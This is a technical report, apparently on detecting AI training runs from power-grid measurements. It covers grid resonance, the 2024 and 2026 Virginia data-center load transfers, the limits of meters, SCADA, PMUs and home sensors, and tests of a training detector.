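Checking only how often a load repeats can miss a resonance, because the shape of the load also matters. In a second model, with a resonance near 0.6 Hz, a square-wave load at 0.2 Hz caused large oscillations because its third harmonic, at three times that frequency, matched the resonance. A load at 0.12 Hz did the same through its fifth harmonic. Training steps of about five or eight seconds can therefore excite a mode that swings every 1.7 seconds. The effect is weaker than that of a direct match, but an observer who saw only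 the grid's response might conclude that the steps were much shorter than they were.

The size of the swings a grid could take also depended on location. In a third model, with five areas and fourteen generators, one connection point could take swings of 217 MW each way, while another in the same area could take only 62 MW. Krajacic and colleagues also tested two data centers in that area whose loads varied at the same cadence. When the loads rose and fell together, the voltage oscillation at the most affected point roughly doubled. When one was half a cycle behind the other, the oscillation fell to about 3% of what a single site caused. Two large training runs could therefore almost disappear from a voltage record at one place, but only by coincidence, because jobs with even slightly different cadences drift in and out of alignment.

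### Several jobs behind one power cap

The July 2026 study by Le Roux Tardif explains how a shared power cap could in theory synchronize separate jobs. Operators use such caps because they often install more equipment than they can run at full power at once. A cap slows jobs that are computing but barely affects jobs that are exchanging data, because the network sets the speed of the exchange. Each job's timing therefore depends on what the others are doing.

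Jobs that synchronize could make the swings in a site's total power draw much larger. Suppose a site runs sixteen similar jobs, each with a power draw that has a standard deviation of 5 MW. The standard deviation of the total is 20 MW if the jobs vary independently, but 80 MW if they rise and fall together. In the second case, the site would look to a utility like a single job sixteen times the size.

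The main cycles of different jobs can lock together only when the lag exceeds half a training step. Le Roux Tardif takes steps of 2 to 6 seconds as typical, so the lag would have to exceed 1 to 3 seconds. Fast electrical caps respond within milliseconds, but slow polling of power readings could add enough delay. A single slow cooling stage could not cause locking, but several in a row might. Locking is most likely among near-identical jobs and less likely when step times vary. In some of the simulations, jobs stayed locked together after the conditions that caused the locking had eased.

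Jobs can also lock partially. If the cap responds a quarter of a step late, it pushes the jobs' main cycles apart but pulls their third multiples together. The jobs could then settle into three groups, each a third of a step apart. Their main cycles would cancel, and the site's total demand would cycle at three times the true cadence. That would mislead anyone using the cadence to work out what was running.

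An operator could test the theory with only two jobs under one cap, as Le Roux Tardif proposes. Without locking, a mix of jobs should weaken the main peak in the spectrum. When Ko and Zhu cut the largest job's share of a site's AI load from 90% to 60%, the peak near 1 Hz shrank as expected, though a component near 1.8 Hz grew.

### A measured swing that faded

In the Dominion case, a line outage in July 2025 left the area around the data center dependent on a single transmission line, and the 10 to 15 MW swing showed up clearly there. At the next major substation, the swing split among two transformers and several other lines. Mishra and colleagues checked the four generators at the nearest power plant, which has a capacity of 700 MW, and found no relevant response in any of them.

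The size of the swings explains part of the difference. Only a small fraction of the 15 MW swing reached that plant, and even all of it would have been about 2% of the plant's capacity, near the threshold at which Shamseldein and colleagues begin to worry about fatigue. Ko and Zhu's western model had seven sites, each with a main swing more than three times as large as the 15 MW one.

The grid beyond the single line was also stronger. The Dominion network is a mesh with many paths, so no one generator had to absorb much of the change. The collapse that Krajacic and colleagues simulated took place on a deliberately weak grid with one nearby generator. In a simulation by Shamseldein and colleagues, a generator on a weak grid also took up more of a load's fluctuation than one on a strong grid.

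Distance from resonance probably helped as well. The Dominion load cycled at 0.4 Hz, above the 0.16 to 0.32 Hz band of the eastern grid's measured modes, while the most alarming simulations have the load cycling at or near a mode's frequency. The reassuring result is most limited on this point, because Mishra and colleagues compared the data center with the power plant only during the 0.4 Hz episode. Over its first year of operation, the data center cycled most often at about 0.2 Hz, which is inside the band. A 15 MW swing from a 100 MW site is also weak evidence of what a gigawatt campus at the end of a long line would do.

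## Why data centers drop off the grid together

On July 22, 2026, data centers in northern Virginia cut their demand by about 3,800 MW in roughly a minute and a half, about 250 times the largest swing Mishra and colleagues recorded in the territory of the same utility, Dominion Energy. Drops like this begin with a fault on the grid, after which the data centers' own protective equipment disconnects them. They don't come from the rhythm of training, but anyone searching a load record for a training run has to be able to recognize them because they are so conspicuous.

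### From a short circuit to a load transfer

A fault is usually a short circuit, such as when lightning strikes a line, a component fails or a crane touches a wire. A huge current flows into the fault, and voltage drops across the surrounding area. Automatic switches called circuit breakers then open at both ends of the line to disconnect it. This normally takes three to six cycles of the alternating current, or 50 to 100 milliseconds, according to *Large Loads and Their Impact on the Grid* (Meier, 2025). Voltage elsewhere then recovers, and people at home notice a flicker at most.

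Computers are more sensitive to voltage dips. Data centers typically follow the ITIC curve, an industry guideline on the dips that computer equipment should survive. Equipment that meets it keeps working through a complete loss of voltage for 20 milliseconds, or a drop to 70% of normal for half a second. A nearby fault can cut the voltage to 30% of normal for 60 milliseconds, which is more than the guideline requires equipment to survive, so the servers might fail unless they have another source of power.

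The UPS, the battery unit between the grid and the servers, protects the servers from voltage dips. When the grid voltage halves, a UPS needs twice the current to deliver the same power, but its input circuit can carry only a limited amount. In slides for NERC's *Emerging Large Loads Technical Conference* (2026), the manufacturer Schneider Electric explained that its traditional units switch to battery when they reach this limit. A heavily loaded unit reaches it in a shallower dip than a lightly loaded one. The switch typically happens after about 3 milliseconds, well before the breakers clear the fault. The UPS then waits for one second of stable voltage and by default takes about ten seconds to move the load back to the grid.

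Other backup systems return load to the grid more slowly. NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, a review of an earlier Virginia event, describes rotary units that use a spinning flywheel to supply power while a diesel engine starts. Staff usually have to transfer the load back by hand. A utility may see demand from a site with rotary units disappear for hours, rather than dip briefly as it does at a site with batteries.

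Any one of these transfers would be harmless, but a single fault lowers the voltage for every site in the area at the same moment, and many sites have similar equipment and settings. Shalin Savalia, an Amazon Web Services engineer giving a personal view in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, blames the industry's habit of copying reference designs between campuses. Each owner also has good reason to choose cautious settings, because an unnecessary switch to battery costs almost nothing, while a crashed rack of servers is very expensive.

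### Three dips and out

Many faults are temporary. Lightning, for example, may leave the line undamaged, so utilities program the breakers to close again automatically. If the fault is still there, the neighborhood has another voltage dip before the breakers reopen. A permanent fault can cause several dips in a minute or two before the breakers stop reclosing, which engineers call a lockout.

Some data centers count these dips. According to NERC, they typically switch to their backup supply after three dips within one minute and stay on it until someone manually reconnects them to the grid. This is presumably because a grid this unsteady may be about to fail altogether. But a normal reclosing sequence, in which a healthy grid tests a broken line, also produces three dips in a minute, so the counter cannot distinguish it from a failing grid.

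At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a lightning arrester, a device that diverts surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia. The breakers at the two ends of the line tried to reclose once together, then twice more each at staggered times. Including the original fault, this caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds. Each dip lasted between 42 and 66 milliseconds, and voltage in the affected area fell to between 25% and 40% of normal.

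About 1,500 MW of demand disappeared. Roughly 1,260 MW left the grid at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, and stayed off for hours. NERC asked the data centers' owners about their equipment and attributes most of the loss to the counting rule. No utility equipment disconnected any of this load. *Data Center Event* (Bauer, 2025) reports that the loss was spread over 25 to 30 substations and about 60 data center load points, each of which lost 2 to 85 MW.

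The frequency reached 60.047 Hz, still within the normal margin, before settling in about four minutes. Voltage rose to 107% of normal because lines lose less voltage when they carry less current, and the capacitor banks that utilities use to hold voltage up under heavy load then push it too high. Dominion's operators switched off nine of these banks within seven minutes. NERC did not consider either change dangerous that evening, but it was concerned that planners had prepared for the sudden loss of large generators and not for a sudden loss of demand on this scale.

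### More cases, and not all of them data centers

Another transfer of about 1,500 MW followed in Dominion's territory on February 17, 2025. Katelynn Vance of Dominion told NERC's conference a year later that several had occurred since July 2024, ranging from 500 to 1,700 MW and affecting 18 to 40 substations at a time. All of them followed line lockouts in northern Virginia. In the first two, the load stayed off the grid for more than three hours, but in the later ones most of it returned within 15 minutes, probably because fewer sites had to reconnect by hand.

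Vance also reported that some data centers rode through the fault without transferring any load, however close they were to it. Meier describes an 80 MW data center in the territory of AEP, an Ohio-based utility, that dropped off after a second reclosing attempt in March 2025, while several other data centers and cryptocurrency mines in the area stayed connected. Ireland's grid operator has had three such events, the largest of 321 MW.

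Texas has the longest list of large loads dropping off the grid, but they are mostly cryptocurrency mines. *ERCOT Large Load Loss/Reduction Events 2020-2024* (Gravois, 2025) lists 24 cases since November 2023, all involving mines. Mines generally have no UPS or backup generators, so their machines stop. By February 2026, the list Gravois showed at NERC's conference also included an industrial plant and some oil and gas sites, but still no data center of the kind that trains AI.

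One of these cases shows that a drop in demand may reveal little about the load that caused it. On May 1, 2024, three mines in far west Texas were each drawing about 67 MW when a fault lowered their voltage to 87% of normal, averaged over the line's three conductors. Two of them lost their entire load and the third lost 8%. Gravois suspects that some facilities have protection systems that ERCOT cannot see and does not include in its models.

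Equipment other than computers can also cause a very large drop in demand. In December 2022, a breaker failed to open and left a fault on the west Texas grid for about a third of a second. Hundreds of customers cut their demand by a total of about 1,560 MW. Oil and gas facilities accounted for the largest identified part, about 420 MW from 24 sites, and ten large electronic loads accounted for 162 MW. The grid's frequency rose to 60.235 Hz. The rise above 60 Hz was five times as large as in Virginia in 2024, when almost the same amount of load was lost, because the Texas grid is much smaller than the eastern one.

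A fault can also take generators off the grid, which makes the size of the lost load even harder to determine. ERCOT (2026) gives preliminary figures for faults near Odessa, Texas, on July 4, 2026, when about 370 MW of demand and 214 MW of generation dropped out. Frequency data alone would show the net effect of the two losses.

### July 22, 2026

The largest event so far took place in Dominion's territory, which is part of the grid run by PJM, the operator for much of the region between Washington, D.C., and Chicago. Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, presented PJM's account of it alongside Dominion's preliminary findings. A conductor had pulled out of its fitting on a 230-kilovolt line, apparently because badly tightened bolts had let the connection overheat. Dominion gives these times:

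| Time (a.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:56:09 | The line trips, recloses at once and trips again |
| 7:56:25 and 7:56:30 | Each end recloses in turn and trips |
| 7:56:33 | Data centers drop 2,970 MW |
| 7:57:25 and 7:57:30 | Each end makes its last attempt, and the line locks out |
| 7:57:40 | Data centers drop another 1,099 MW |

The breakers followed almost exactly the same schedule as in 2024, when they tried to reclose at staggered times, 16, 21, 76 and 81 seconds after the first fault. By the first loss, the area had had about four dips in 21 seconds, enough to trigger a rule that counts three dips per minute. That rule is a plausible cause, but the August findings do not name it. Wharton says only that the transfer was probably due to how the data centers respond to voltage disturbances.

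PJM explains the second loss differently. According to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event*, the first data centers to leave raised the voltage by doing so, and others then transferred because it was too high. If so, data centers that had ridden out the original fault left because their neighbors had. But the last two reclosing attempts came 15 and 10 seconds before the second loss, so new voltage dips may have contributed.

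The frequency peaked at 60.092 Hz, just below the normal upper limit of 60.1 Hz. By PJM's own measure, supply exceeded demand by as much as 3,928 MW. Operators brought the excess back within limits in nine minutes, well within the 30 that NERC's standard allows. Some capacitor banks switched off automatically, and operators took further steps to lower the voltage. The data centers returned to the grid within half an hour. *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid* (McLaughlin, 2026) reported the same day that household sensors had detected the disturbance as far away as Chicago.

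PJM and Savalia disagree about what went wrong in these events. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said the data centers are "too sensitive to the kind of voltage that they like". Savalia argues in Power Magazine that the 2024 loss was a coordination failure, because nobody had matched the data centers' counters to the utility's reclosing schedule. NERC's findings support Savalia on 2024, since most of the lasting loss came on the third dip, not the first. PJM's *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026) partly reflects Savalia's argument, as it would bar data centers from transferring on a count of dips alone unless their equipment requires it. Both explanations can apply in 2026, when high voltage apparently caused more than a quarter of the loss.

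### Three totals for one event

PJM puts the loss at about 3,800 MW or nearly 3,900 MW, depending on the account. The two drops in Dominion's timeline add up to 4,069 MW, but the figures measure different things.

Load across PJM's whole territory fell from 99,984 to 96,205 MW, a drop of 3,779 MW. In Dominion's zone, which is part of PJM, load fell from 17,448 to 13,579 MW, a drop of 3,869 MW, or 22% of the zone's demand. The zone's drop was about 90 MW larger than PJM's, probably because demand elsewhere in PJM rose between the readings, as would be normal just before 8 a.m. on a summer weekday. The two sets of readings may also cover slightly different moments.

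The sum of the two drops is another 200 MW higher, most likely because some sites from the first drop had already returned before the second. A battery UPS can be back on the grid in about ten seconds. The sum leaves out this recovery, while the zone's before-and-after readings include it, so the best figure for the net loss is 3.8 to 3.9 GW.

The times are harder to reconcile. PJM's lowest marked load reading came at 7:56:45, almost a minute before Dominion's time for the second drop. By then the load had fallen by 3,779 MW, far more than the 2,970 MW of the first drop. Delays in collecting readings from many substations could explain part of the gap, but the preliminary findings don't resolve it. Matching a load record to the log of a computing job would require more accurate times.

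### What a disconnection reveals about the workload

An event like this shows where the voltage-sensitive load in an area is. An observer can see which substations lost demand and how much. Each loss gives a minimum for the data center load that the substation serves, because some sites stay connected through the disturbance. Dominion lists maximum loads of 4,248 MW for the data centers in Loudoun County and 2,186 MW for those in Prince William County, the two areas where the 2026 transfers took place. The net loss was 60% of their combined maximum. The difference reflects sites that stayed connected or were running below their maximum.

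Substation readings rarely isolate a single customer. Dominion has detailed recordings from across its transmission network, but Vance said the utility could not tell how an individual data center had behaved without a fast meter at that site's connection.

The drop also doesn't show what the computers were doing. A UPS switches to battery when grid voltage dips, responding to the voltage and current at its own terminals. A building full of email servers and one training a language model could therefore drop off at the same instant and look the same. The workload has only a small effect. A heavily loaded UPS switches sooner, so a shallow dip might disconnect a site whose chips are computing but not one whose chips are waiting. That would be a poor test for training, because any busy site would also switch sooner.

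A sudden drop can also come from a training job that crashes or finishes, which would be of real interest to an inspector. The circumstances usually separate the two cases:

| | Load transfer | Training cycle | End or crash of a training job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Abnormal grid voltage | The training steps | The job itself |
| Sites affected | Often dozens at once | Usually one | Usually one |
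| Pattern | One or two drops, with a return after seconds to hours | A rise and fall every second to tens of seconds | One drop, with a recovery if the job restarts |
| Computing | Continues on backup power | Continues | Stops |

The last row could mislead someone trying to date a run. If the backup supply covers the training chips, training continues even though the utility's meter shows the site's demand disappearing. In July 2024, most of the lost load stayed off the grid for hours. A utility could mistake such a gap for the end of one run and the start of another.

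No official account of the Virginia events attributes the lost load to AI training. NERC's review of 2024 describes it only as "data center-type load". The PJM and Dominion slides on the 2026 event mention AI training only in a draft NERC definition of a computational load site, which also covers ordinary software services and cryptocurrency mining. PJM's latest account, PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026), describes data centers reacting to a routine disturbance on the transmission system. Meier, an ERCOT engineer, does not link trips to training and lists them separately from oscillations.

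This omission is weak evidence that no training was under way, because utilities often don't know what their customers' servers are running. Most of what is known about the sites suggests they were doing other work. The load points in the 2024 event each lost at most 85 MW, much less than the new training campuses draw, although one campus can have several load points. Dominion also says that the two Virginia areas handle 70% of the world's internet traffic. Some of the load that transferred may well have been training, but no published information could confirm it.

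In ERCOT's search for these events, Gravois looked for moments when the combined demand of large loads fell by more than 100 MW while grid instruments detected a fault and the frequency jumped. An inspector could run a similar check on a single site's record and discard any drop that coincides with a fault. The remaining drops would include planned shutdowns and equipment failures inside the building as well as interrupted training jobs. At a site with a large run, they would also far outnumber the drops caused by grid faults, if Meta's experience is typical. Its Llama 3 job had almost eight unplanned interruptions a day, while PJM counts three major load transfers in two years.

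## What grid instruments record

Whether an inspector could find a training run in a utility's files depends on which instruments the utility had near the site and how often they took readings. These instruments record anywhere from one reading an hour to thousands a second.

Billing meters measure the energy a customer pays for. Sense, which sells home energy monitors, says that smart meters take a reading every hour or every 15 minutes and that utilities receive it about 36 hours later. A data center's meter may be able to do more, but billing doesn't require it.

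Utility control rooms rely on SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which collects substation readings every one to five seconds, according to *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues, 2026). The study, from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), deals mainly with two faster instruments. A phasor measurement unit (PMU) reports time-stamped estimates of voltage and current, usually 30 or 60 times a second. A point-on-wave recorder samples the raw alternating waveform several hundred to tens of thousands of times a second.

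| Instrument | Readings of one quantity per day | Usual location | A one-second power cycle in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing meter | 24 to 96 | The customer's connection | Invisible |
| SCADA | About 22,000, at one every 4 seconds | Substations and major lines | Scattered values, a false slow cycle or a flat line |
| PMU | 2.6 million, at 30 a second | Selected substations | A clear cycle of almost the right size |
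| Point-on-wave recorder | 83 million, at 960 a second | Selected substations | The full cycle with its fast details, if the recorder saved it |

An instrument's readings also depend on where it is installed. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* distinguishes four places to measure a data center: inside the computing equipment, at the racks, at the main switchboard, and at the point of interconnection, where the site joins the grid. A utility normally has access only to the point of interconnection. NASPI (2026), a US initiative on grid measurement, recommends measuring there even when a data center is part of a microgrid. If the only instrument is at a substation farther away, its readings may combine the loads of several customers.

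### What averages and snapshots do to a cycle

A billing meter records the average power over each interval, and averaging shrinks anything that repeats quickly. If a load follows a sine wave of frequency f, averaging over a window of τ seconds multiplies the size of the wave by

|sin(πfτ) ÷ (πfτ)|

Averaging a 1 Hz cycle over a half-second window reduces its swing to sin(π/2) ÷ (π/2), or 0.64, of its original size. The cluster of 100,000 H100s in the earlier example produced a sine wave that swung 24.9 MW above and below its average. A record of half-second averages would show 15.9 MW each way, which is still easy to see. With a one-second window, each average covers one full cycle and the wave disappears.

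Over 15 minutes, πfτ is about 2,830, so at most 0.035% of the wave survives, or less than 9 kW of the original 24.9 MW. The billing record still shows the site's average demand, and it could show that demand rose one week and fell two months later, but it does not show the training steps.

SCADA often takes snapshots instead, and these can produce a false cycle in the record, an error called aliasing. Suppose a load cycles at 0.4 Hz, once every 2.5 seconds, and the control room gets a reading every 4 seconds. The load completes 1.6 cycles between readings, 0.4 of a cycle short of two. Because the readings don't capture how many whole cycles have passed, they look the same as if the load had moved 0.4 of a cycle backward. At 0.4 of a cycle every 4 seconds, the false cycle repeats every 10 seconds, or at 0.1 Hz.

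In general, the false frequency is |f − nF|, where F is the number of readings per second and n is the whole number that gives the smallest result. In this example, F is 0.25 and n is 2. True cycles of 0.15, 0.35, 0.6 or 0.9 Hz would all produce the same false 0.1 Hz, so an analyst with only this record cannot work out how long the training steps were. A cycle of exactly 1 Hz would not show up at all, because every reading would fall at the same point in the cycle. At 1.01 Hz, the readings would drift slowly through the cycle, and the load would appear to rise and fall every 100 seconds.

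Snapshots preserve the size of a swing fairly well. With enough readings, some will land near the peaks and some near the troughs, provided the swings aren't synchronized with the reading interval. If the telemetry averages over the 4 seconds before it reports, only 19% of a 0.4 Hz wave's amplitude remains, and the wave still appears at the wrong frequency. SCADA data might therefore show that a site's demand fluctuates unusually without showing the frequency of the fluctuations.

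### Where PMUs work well

A phasor measurement unit (PMU) samples the waveform thousands of times a second, fits a 60 Hz wave to a short stretch of those samples, and reports only the size and timing of the fitted wave. This method captures slow changes well but fast ones poorly.

When a load cycles once a second, the amplitude of its 60 Hz current rises and falls once a second, which adds small components to the waveform at 59 and 61 Hz. A 20 Hz fluctuation adds them at 40 and 80 Hz. The PMU filters out components far from 60 Hz because they would disturb its estimate of the main wave, so it keeps the 1 Hz cycle but removes most of the 20 Hz fluctuation.

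The international standard for phasor measurement units (PMUs) guarantees accuracy only for oscillations up to 2 Hz in the faster-responding class of device and up to 5 Hz in the more selective class. Reporting more often does not raise these limits. Chatterjee and colleagues describe laboratory tests in which a commercial PMU measured artificial oscillations. At 5 Hz, it reported their full amplitude. At 8 Hz, with 60 reports a second, it understated their amplitude by 9%. At 27 Hz, it understated it by 72% in one configuration and missed the oscillations almost entirely in the other.

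A loss of that kind can hide a violation of a utility's rules. In one simulation, waveform data showed a 20 Hz oscillation of 4.8 MW, which exceeded the 3.5 MW limit set by a Long Island utility. In simulated PMU data, the same oscillation appeared to stay under the limit, even at 120 reports a second. For a 1 Hz oscillation, the two methods gave essentially the same size.

Aliasing affects PMUs as well. In October 2024, a PMU at a large Texas cryptocurrency-mining site showed power swinging by 25 MW at about 7.5 Hz. A waveform recorder at the same location, taking 20 samples per cycle, showed that the real swing was 50 MW at about 23 Hz. (Shamseldein and colleagues give the size as 37 MW for what appears to be the same case.) The PMU reported 30 times a second, and at that rate a 23 Hz swing appears at about 7 Hz (30 minus 23), close to the frequency it recorded.

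These failures matter a great deal for protecting turbine shafts but much less for finding a training run, because training steps mostly repeat at 1 Hz or below, where PMUs are reliable. A PMU misses the fast detail within each step and somewhat blurs the drop in load when the chips stop computing. That detail might help an analyst recognize training, but the analyst can measure how often the steps repeat without it.

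### The price of keeping the waveform

Point-on-wave recorders can capture everything of interest, and utilities already own many of them, but they are usually digital fault recorders, which save a short stretch of waveform only when something abnormal happens. A training run could cycle for weeks without crossing the threshold that triggers a recording, and the archive would then contain nothing about it. Ordinary power-quality meters are not much help either, because, according to Chatterjee and colleagues, they mostly lack the resolution to separate narrow frequency bands.

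Continuous recording takes a lot of storage and bandwidth. In a Dominion pilot, 66 substations sent in waveforms sampled 960 times a second, which came to about 3.9 terabytes a day, or 59 gigabytes per substation. Moving a day's data to the central servers took several hours, even over gigabit-per-second links.

Chatterjee and colleagues describe a compromise in which equipment at the substation analyzes the waveform and sends only a summary to the control room. *Monitoring Oscillations from Large Data Centers* (Jenkins, 2026), written for and funded by the US Department of Energy, presents combining PMUs and waveform recorders as the practical choice. The substation summaries would give the frequency, size and duration of each oscillation. Engineers want them for protecting equipment, but such a log for one data center would also be close to what an inspector needs, and small enough to keep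 for years.

### The swing that looked like a fault

Dominion's study of the 10 to 15 MW swings shows what a utility can and cannot learn from PMU data. After the line outage of July 2025, power swung on the only line still feeding the area around the 100 MW data center. SCADA readings caught the peaks only some of the time, so an alarm for 90% of the line's thermal limit kept turning on and off. Operators suspected that the outage had made the grid unstable, reasonably, because Dominion had seen unstable equipment on a weakened grid before.

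Mishra and colleagues first examined the frequency spectrum of the power on the line. After the outage, it had strong new peaks at 0.4 Hz and its multiples. They then separated active power, which does useful work, from reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment and the grid and mainly affects voltage. Oscillations in Dominion's territory often involve voltage and reactive power, but this one was mostly in active power, as expected if a customer's consumption was rising and falling.

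To find the customer, Mishra and colleagues compared the strength of the cycle at different points in the area. It was strong at one of the data center's two supply points and absent at the other. The two normally carried about equal shares of the load, but older records showed that the site had shifted load from one to the other that month. The cycle was just as strong on the line feeding the data center, so its strength could not prove that the data center was the source. The researchers therefore compared the timing of the power and voltage changes. At the data center, the timing matched what they expected if its load was driving the voltage.

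A 24-hour record showed that the outage had not set off the cycling, since the data center had been cycling in the same way earlier in the day. The cycling happened to stop shortly before the outage and then resume, so short recordings from just before and just after made the outage look like the cause. The outage had only pushed the flow onto one line, where the cycle became easy to see. The nearest power plant showed no effect, but Mishra and colleagues warn that a standard alarm, which responds to the total energy of an oscillation, would probably have classified the event as instability.

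They then looked back to June 2024, when the supply point came into service. A year of data at 30 readings a second was too much to process, so they used coarser copies that Dominion's database stores alongside the original. These still preserve cycles below 1 Hz. The load turned out to have several distinct habits, each lasting at least several days:

- **0.7 Hz**, a cycle every 1.4 seconds, dominated from mid-June to early September 2024 and never returned.
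- **0.4 Hz**, a cycle every 2.5 seconds, first appeared almost a year after the supply point entered service.
- **0.2 Hz**, a cycle every 5 seconds, was the most common. In December 2024 its frequency kept wandering, but in 2025 it held steady, and Mishra and colleagues question whether the two had the same cause.

The paper doesn't identify the computation behind any of these patterns. Its introduction mentions AI training as one reason data center loads vary, and it calls the 0.4 Hz pattern the load's normal duty cycle. A later account, *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*, cites the 0.4 Hz cycle directly after explaining that AI training makes demand swing, so a reader could assume that Dominion had recorded a training run.

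A training run may have caused these cycles. All three cadences are plausible for large training jobs, and a job would explain a steady cycle that lasts for days and then changes. The December 2024 cycle fits less well because its cadence varied, and the cadence of a single training run should hardly vary. Cooling equipment and power controls can also produce steady cycles. Mishra and colleagues say that talking to customers is valuable but impractical at scale, and that utilities need to learn more from measurements. For identifying a training run, though, the site's job log from those weeks would have been more useful than another year of PMU data.

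### Flickering lights at 14.7 Hz

In the earlier Dominion case, the oscillation came from equipment. Staff at three substations noticed flickering in June 2022. The oscillation began after four units at a nearby hydroelectric plant shut down, lasted about two hours, and stopped soon after a change in the settings of a device that regulates voltage. *Understanding the Inception of 14.7 Hz Oscillations Emerging from a Data Center* (Mishra, Vanfretti and colleagues, 2025) describes the investigation.

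Dominion's stored PMU data had 30 readings a second, so the oscillation that appeared at 14.7 Hz could have been a 15.3 Hz oscillation shifted by aliasing. A fault recorder at one of the data center substations happened to trigger and saved six minutes of waveform, including the start of the oscillation. The waveform confirmed that the frequency was 14.7 Hz.

The oscillation was strongest in reactive power and flowed outward from the data center area. Two nearby solar plants could not have contributed, because it was night and they had no equipment for supplying reactive power then. Mishra and colleagues found that a natural oscillation of the local system, at 10 to 11 Hz, had been losing its damping beforehand. Once it became unstable, it jumped to about 14.7 Hz and persisted. The data center's owner then confirmed that the input stage of its UPS units was responsible, so the same oscillation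 could have occurred whatever the servers were computing.

The same recordings also show a pattern that looks much more like a workload. Voltage near the data center dipped sharply once every second, and the dips grew larger for about 10 seconds in every minute. The dips produced spectral peaks at 1 Hz and its multiples, both before and during the 14.7 Hz oscillation. Each of the larger dips set off a brief 10 to 11 Hz vibration, which let the engineers measure the decline in damping. They suggest that the one-minute pattern might reflect a data center's duty cycle, but they did not trace the source. In earlier work, they had found a once-a-minute dip visible throughout the network.

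A control circuit can produce a steady 1 Hz spectral line, which someone searching for training could easily mistake for a run with one-second steps. *From Grid to Chip* (2026), a survey of data center power systems, lists a 2023 case in which a data center's power electronics unintentionally cycled once a second and repeatedly set off an 11 Hz oscillation in the grid. The cycling was in active power, so separating active from reactive power would not have shown that it was an equipment problem. Its regularity would not have shown this either, because control circuits are at least as regular as training software.

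### When demand suddenly falls

A sudden drop in demand can be just as ambiguous. *Data Center Load Reductions* (Albustami, Taha and colleagues, 2026) examines whether voltage and current at the point of interconnection can show if a data center switched to backup supply or its computing fell, as when a training job pauses.

Once the grid has settled, moving equipment to batteries can look the same in grid measurements as computers cutting their power. If a fifth of a site's equipment moves to batteries while the computers keep working at full power, the grid supplies 80% of the earlier load. It also supplies 80% if all the equipment stays connected and the computers cut their power by a fifth. Albustami and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model where power demand doesn't depend on voltage, no analysis of voltage and current can distinguish these cases, however precise the instruments.

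The first moments after the drop give more evidence of whether equipment disconnected or computing fell. Protective equipment can cut the current abruptly, while power supplies smooth out a change in computing. Detecting this difference requires a fast enough recorder and a drop that is large compared with the measurement noise. In computer models of data centers, more than 99% of the small current remaining after a complete disconnection was reactive, because the input filters stayed energized. After a fall in computing, the reactive share was 28 to 45%. But one partial disconnection gave 40%, so this test works only when everything disconnects.

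For the remaining cases, Albustami and colleagues propose adding data on the computers' power demand, measured independently of the grid connection. They tested this on models, not at a working data center. The operator would also have to share the data, and an inspector with access to it would already know a good deal about what the site was running.

### Sensors in people's homes

The Ting sensor belongs to a household, whereas the instruments described so far belong to a utility, a grid operator or the data center. It plugs into an ordinary 120-volt outlet, connects through the home's Wi-Fi and monitors for electrical faults that could start a fire. Its maker, Ting Labs, has about 1.4 million of them, which form a measuring network that no utility controls.

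The sensors recorded the July 2026 disconnection in Virginia. Ting Labs puts the start at 7:56:09 a.m., the same second Dominion says the line tripped. Voltage first sagged deeply across northern Virginia and Maryland, then rose as the data centers disconnected from the grid. Small voltage changes reached the far western end of the eastern grid. The strongest effects lasted about two minutes, and frequency took close to ten minutes to recover.

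So an outsider with no access to utility data could establish when the disturbance began, roughly where it was centered and how far it spread. Ting Labs relies on public reports for the line fault and the switch to backup supply. The 3 GW figure that McLaughlin reported on the day came from PJM. Ting Labs describes the loss as almost instantaneous, but Wharton includes a Dominion timeline with two separate drops.

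The sensors' frequency readings give a rough estimate of the size of the loss. In July 2024, a loss of about 1,500 MW raised the eastern grid's frequency to 60.047 Hz. In the July 2026 loss, frequency peaked at 60.092 Hz. Scaling the 2024 loss by the rise above 60 Hz gives 1,500 × 0.092 ÷ 0.047, or about 2,900 MW for 2026. The true figure was 3,800 to 3,900 MW, so the estimate is about a quarter too low. This may be because frequency was probably not at exactly 60 Hz before either event, different generators were running, and the 2026 load dropped in two steps.

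By the same arithmetic, a change of 15 MW, the largest swing in Dominion's study, would move the eastern grid's frequency by less than 0.0005 Hz, which makes training hard to detect this way. A cycle lasting a few seconds would usually move the frequency even less, because the generators' spinning mass absorbs brief changes, unless the cycle matched a natural frequency of the grid. Voltage is more promising close to the site, but a home's voltage also shifts when a neighbor's air conditioner starts. The sensors also could not distinguish two sites in the same area, because they measure nothing at the data center's own connection.

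Home sensors can detect grid oscillations that are large enough. *Spain Outage* (Laughner, 2026) shows voltage and frequency recorded in homes in Spain during the hours before the Iberian blackout of April 28, 2025. The records cover two periods of oscillation in the half hour before the collapse, both of which grid operators also detected. Laughner says the data quickly ruled out weather as the origin of the blackout, though the investigation into its root cause was still going on.

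The network also measures harmonic distortion, which the company (Whisker Labs in Laughner's slides) promotes as a way to find areas with poor-quality power. These measurements would not reveal training steps either, because harmonics are multiples of 60 Hz, such as 180 and 300 Hz, while a load that cycles once a second adds components at 59 and 61 Hz. High distortion near a data center might reveal something about its power supplies, but not whether its chips were training a model.

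## Telling training apart from other loads

A PMU at a data center's grid connection can record a power cycle that repeats once a second, but the cause could be a training run, a control circuit or a regular stream of user requests. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested a detector on simulated data centers, the most direct attempt so far to recognize training in such a record.

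### Two versions of one site

The test compares two versions of a simulated site, one in which a large training run has 90% of the site's peak computing power and one in which inference has that share. In both versions, four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs share the remaining 10%, so the detector has to find the large run's cycles among weaker ones of the same kind.

The training signal comes from Ko and Zhu's load model and repeats at 0.5 to 1.5 Hz. Each run computes for 55 to 80% of each step. Random variation in step length broadens the spectral line but does not shift its center.

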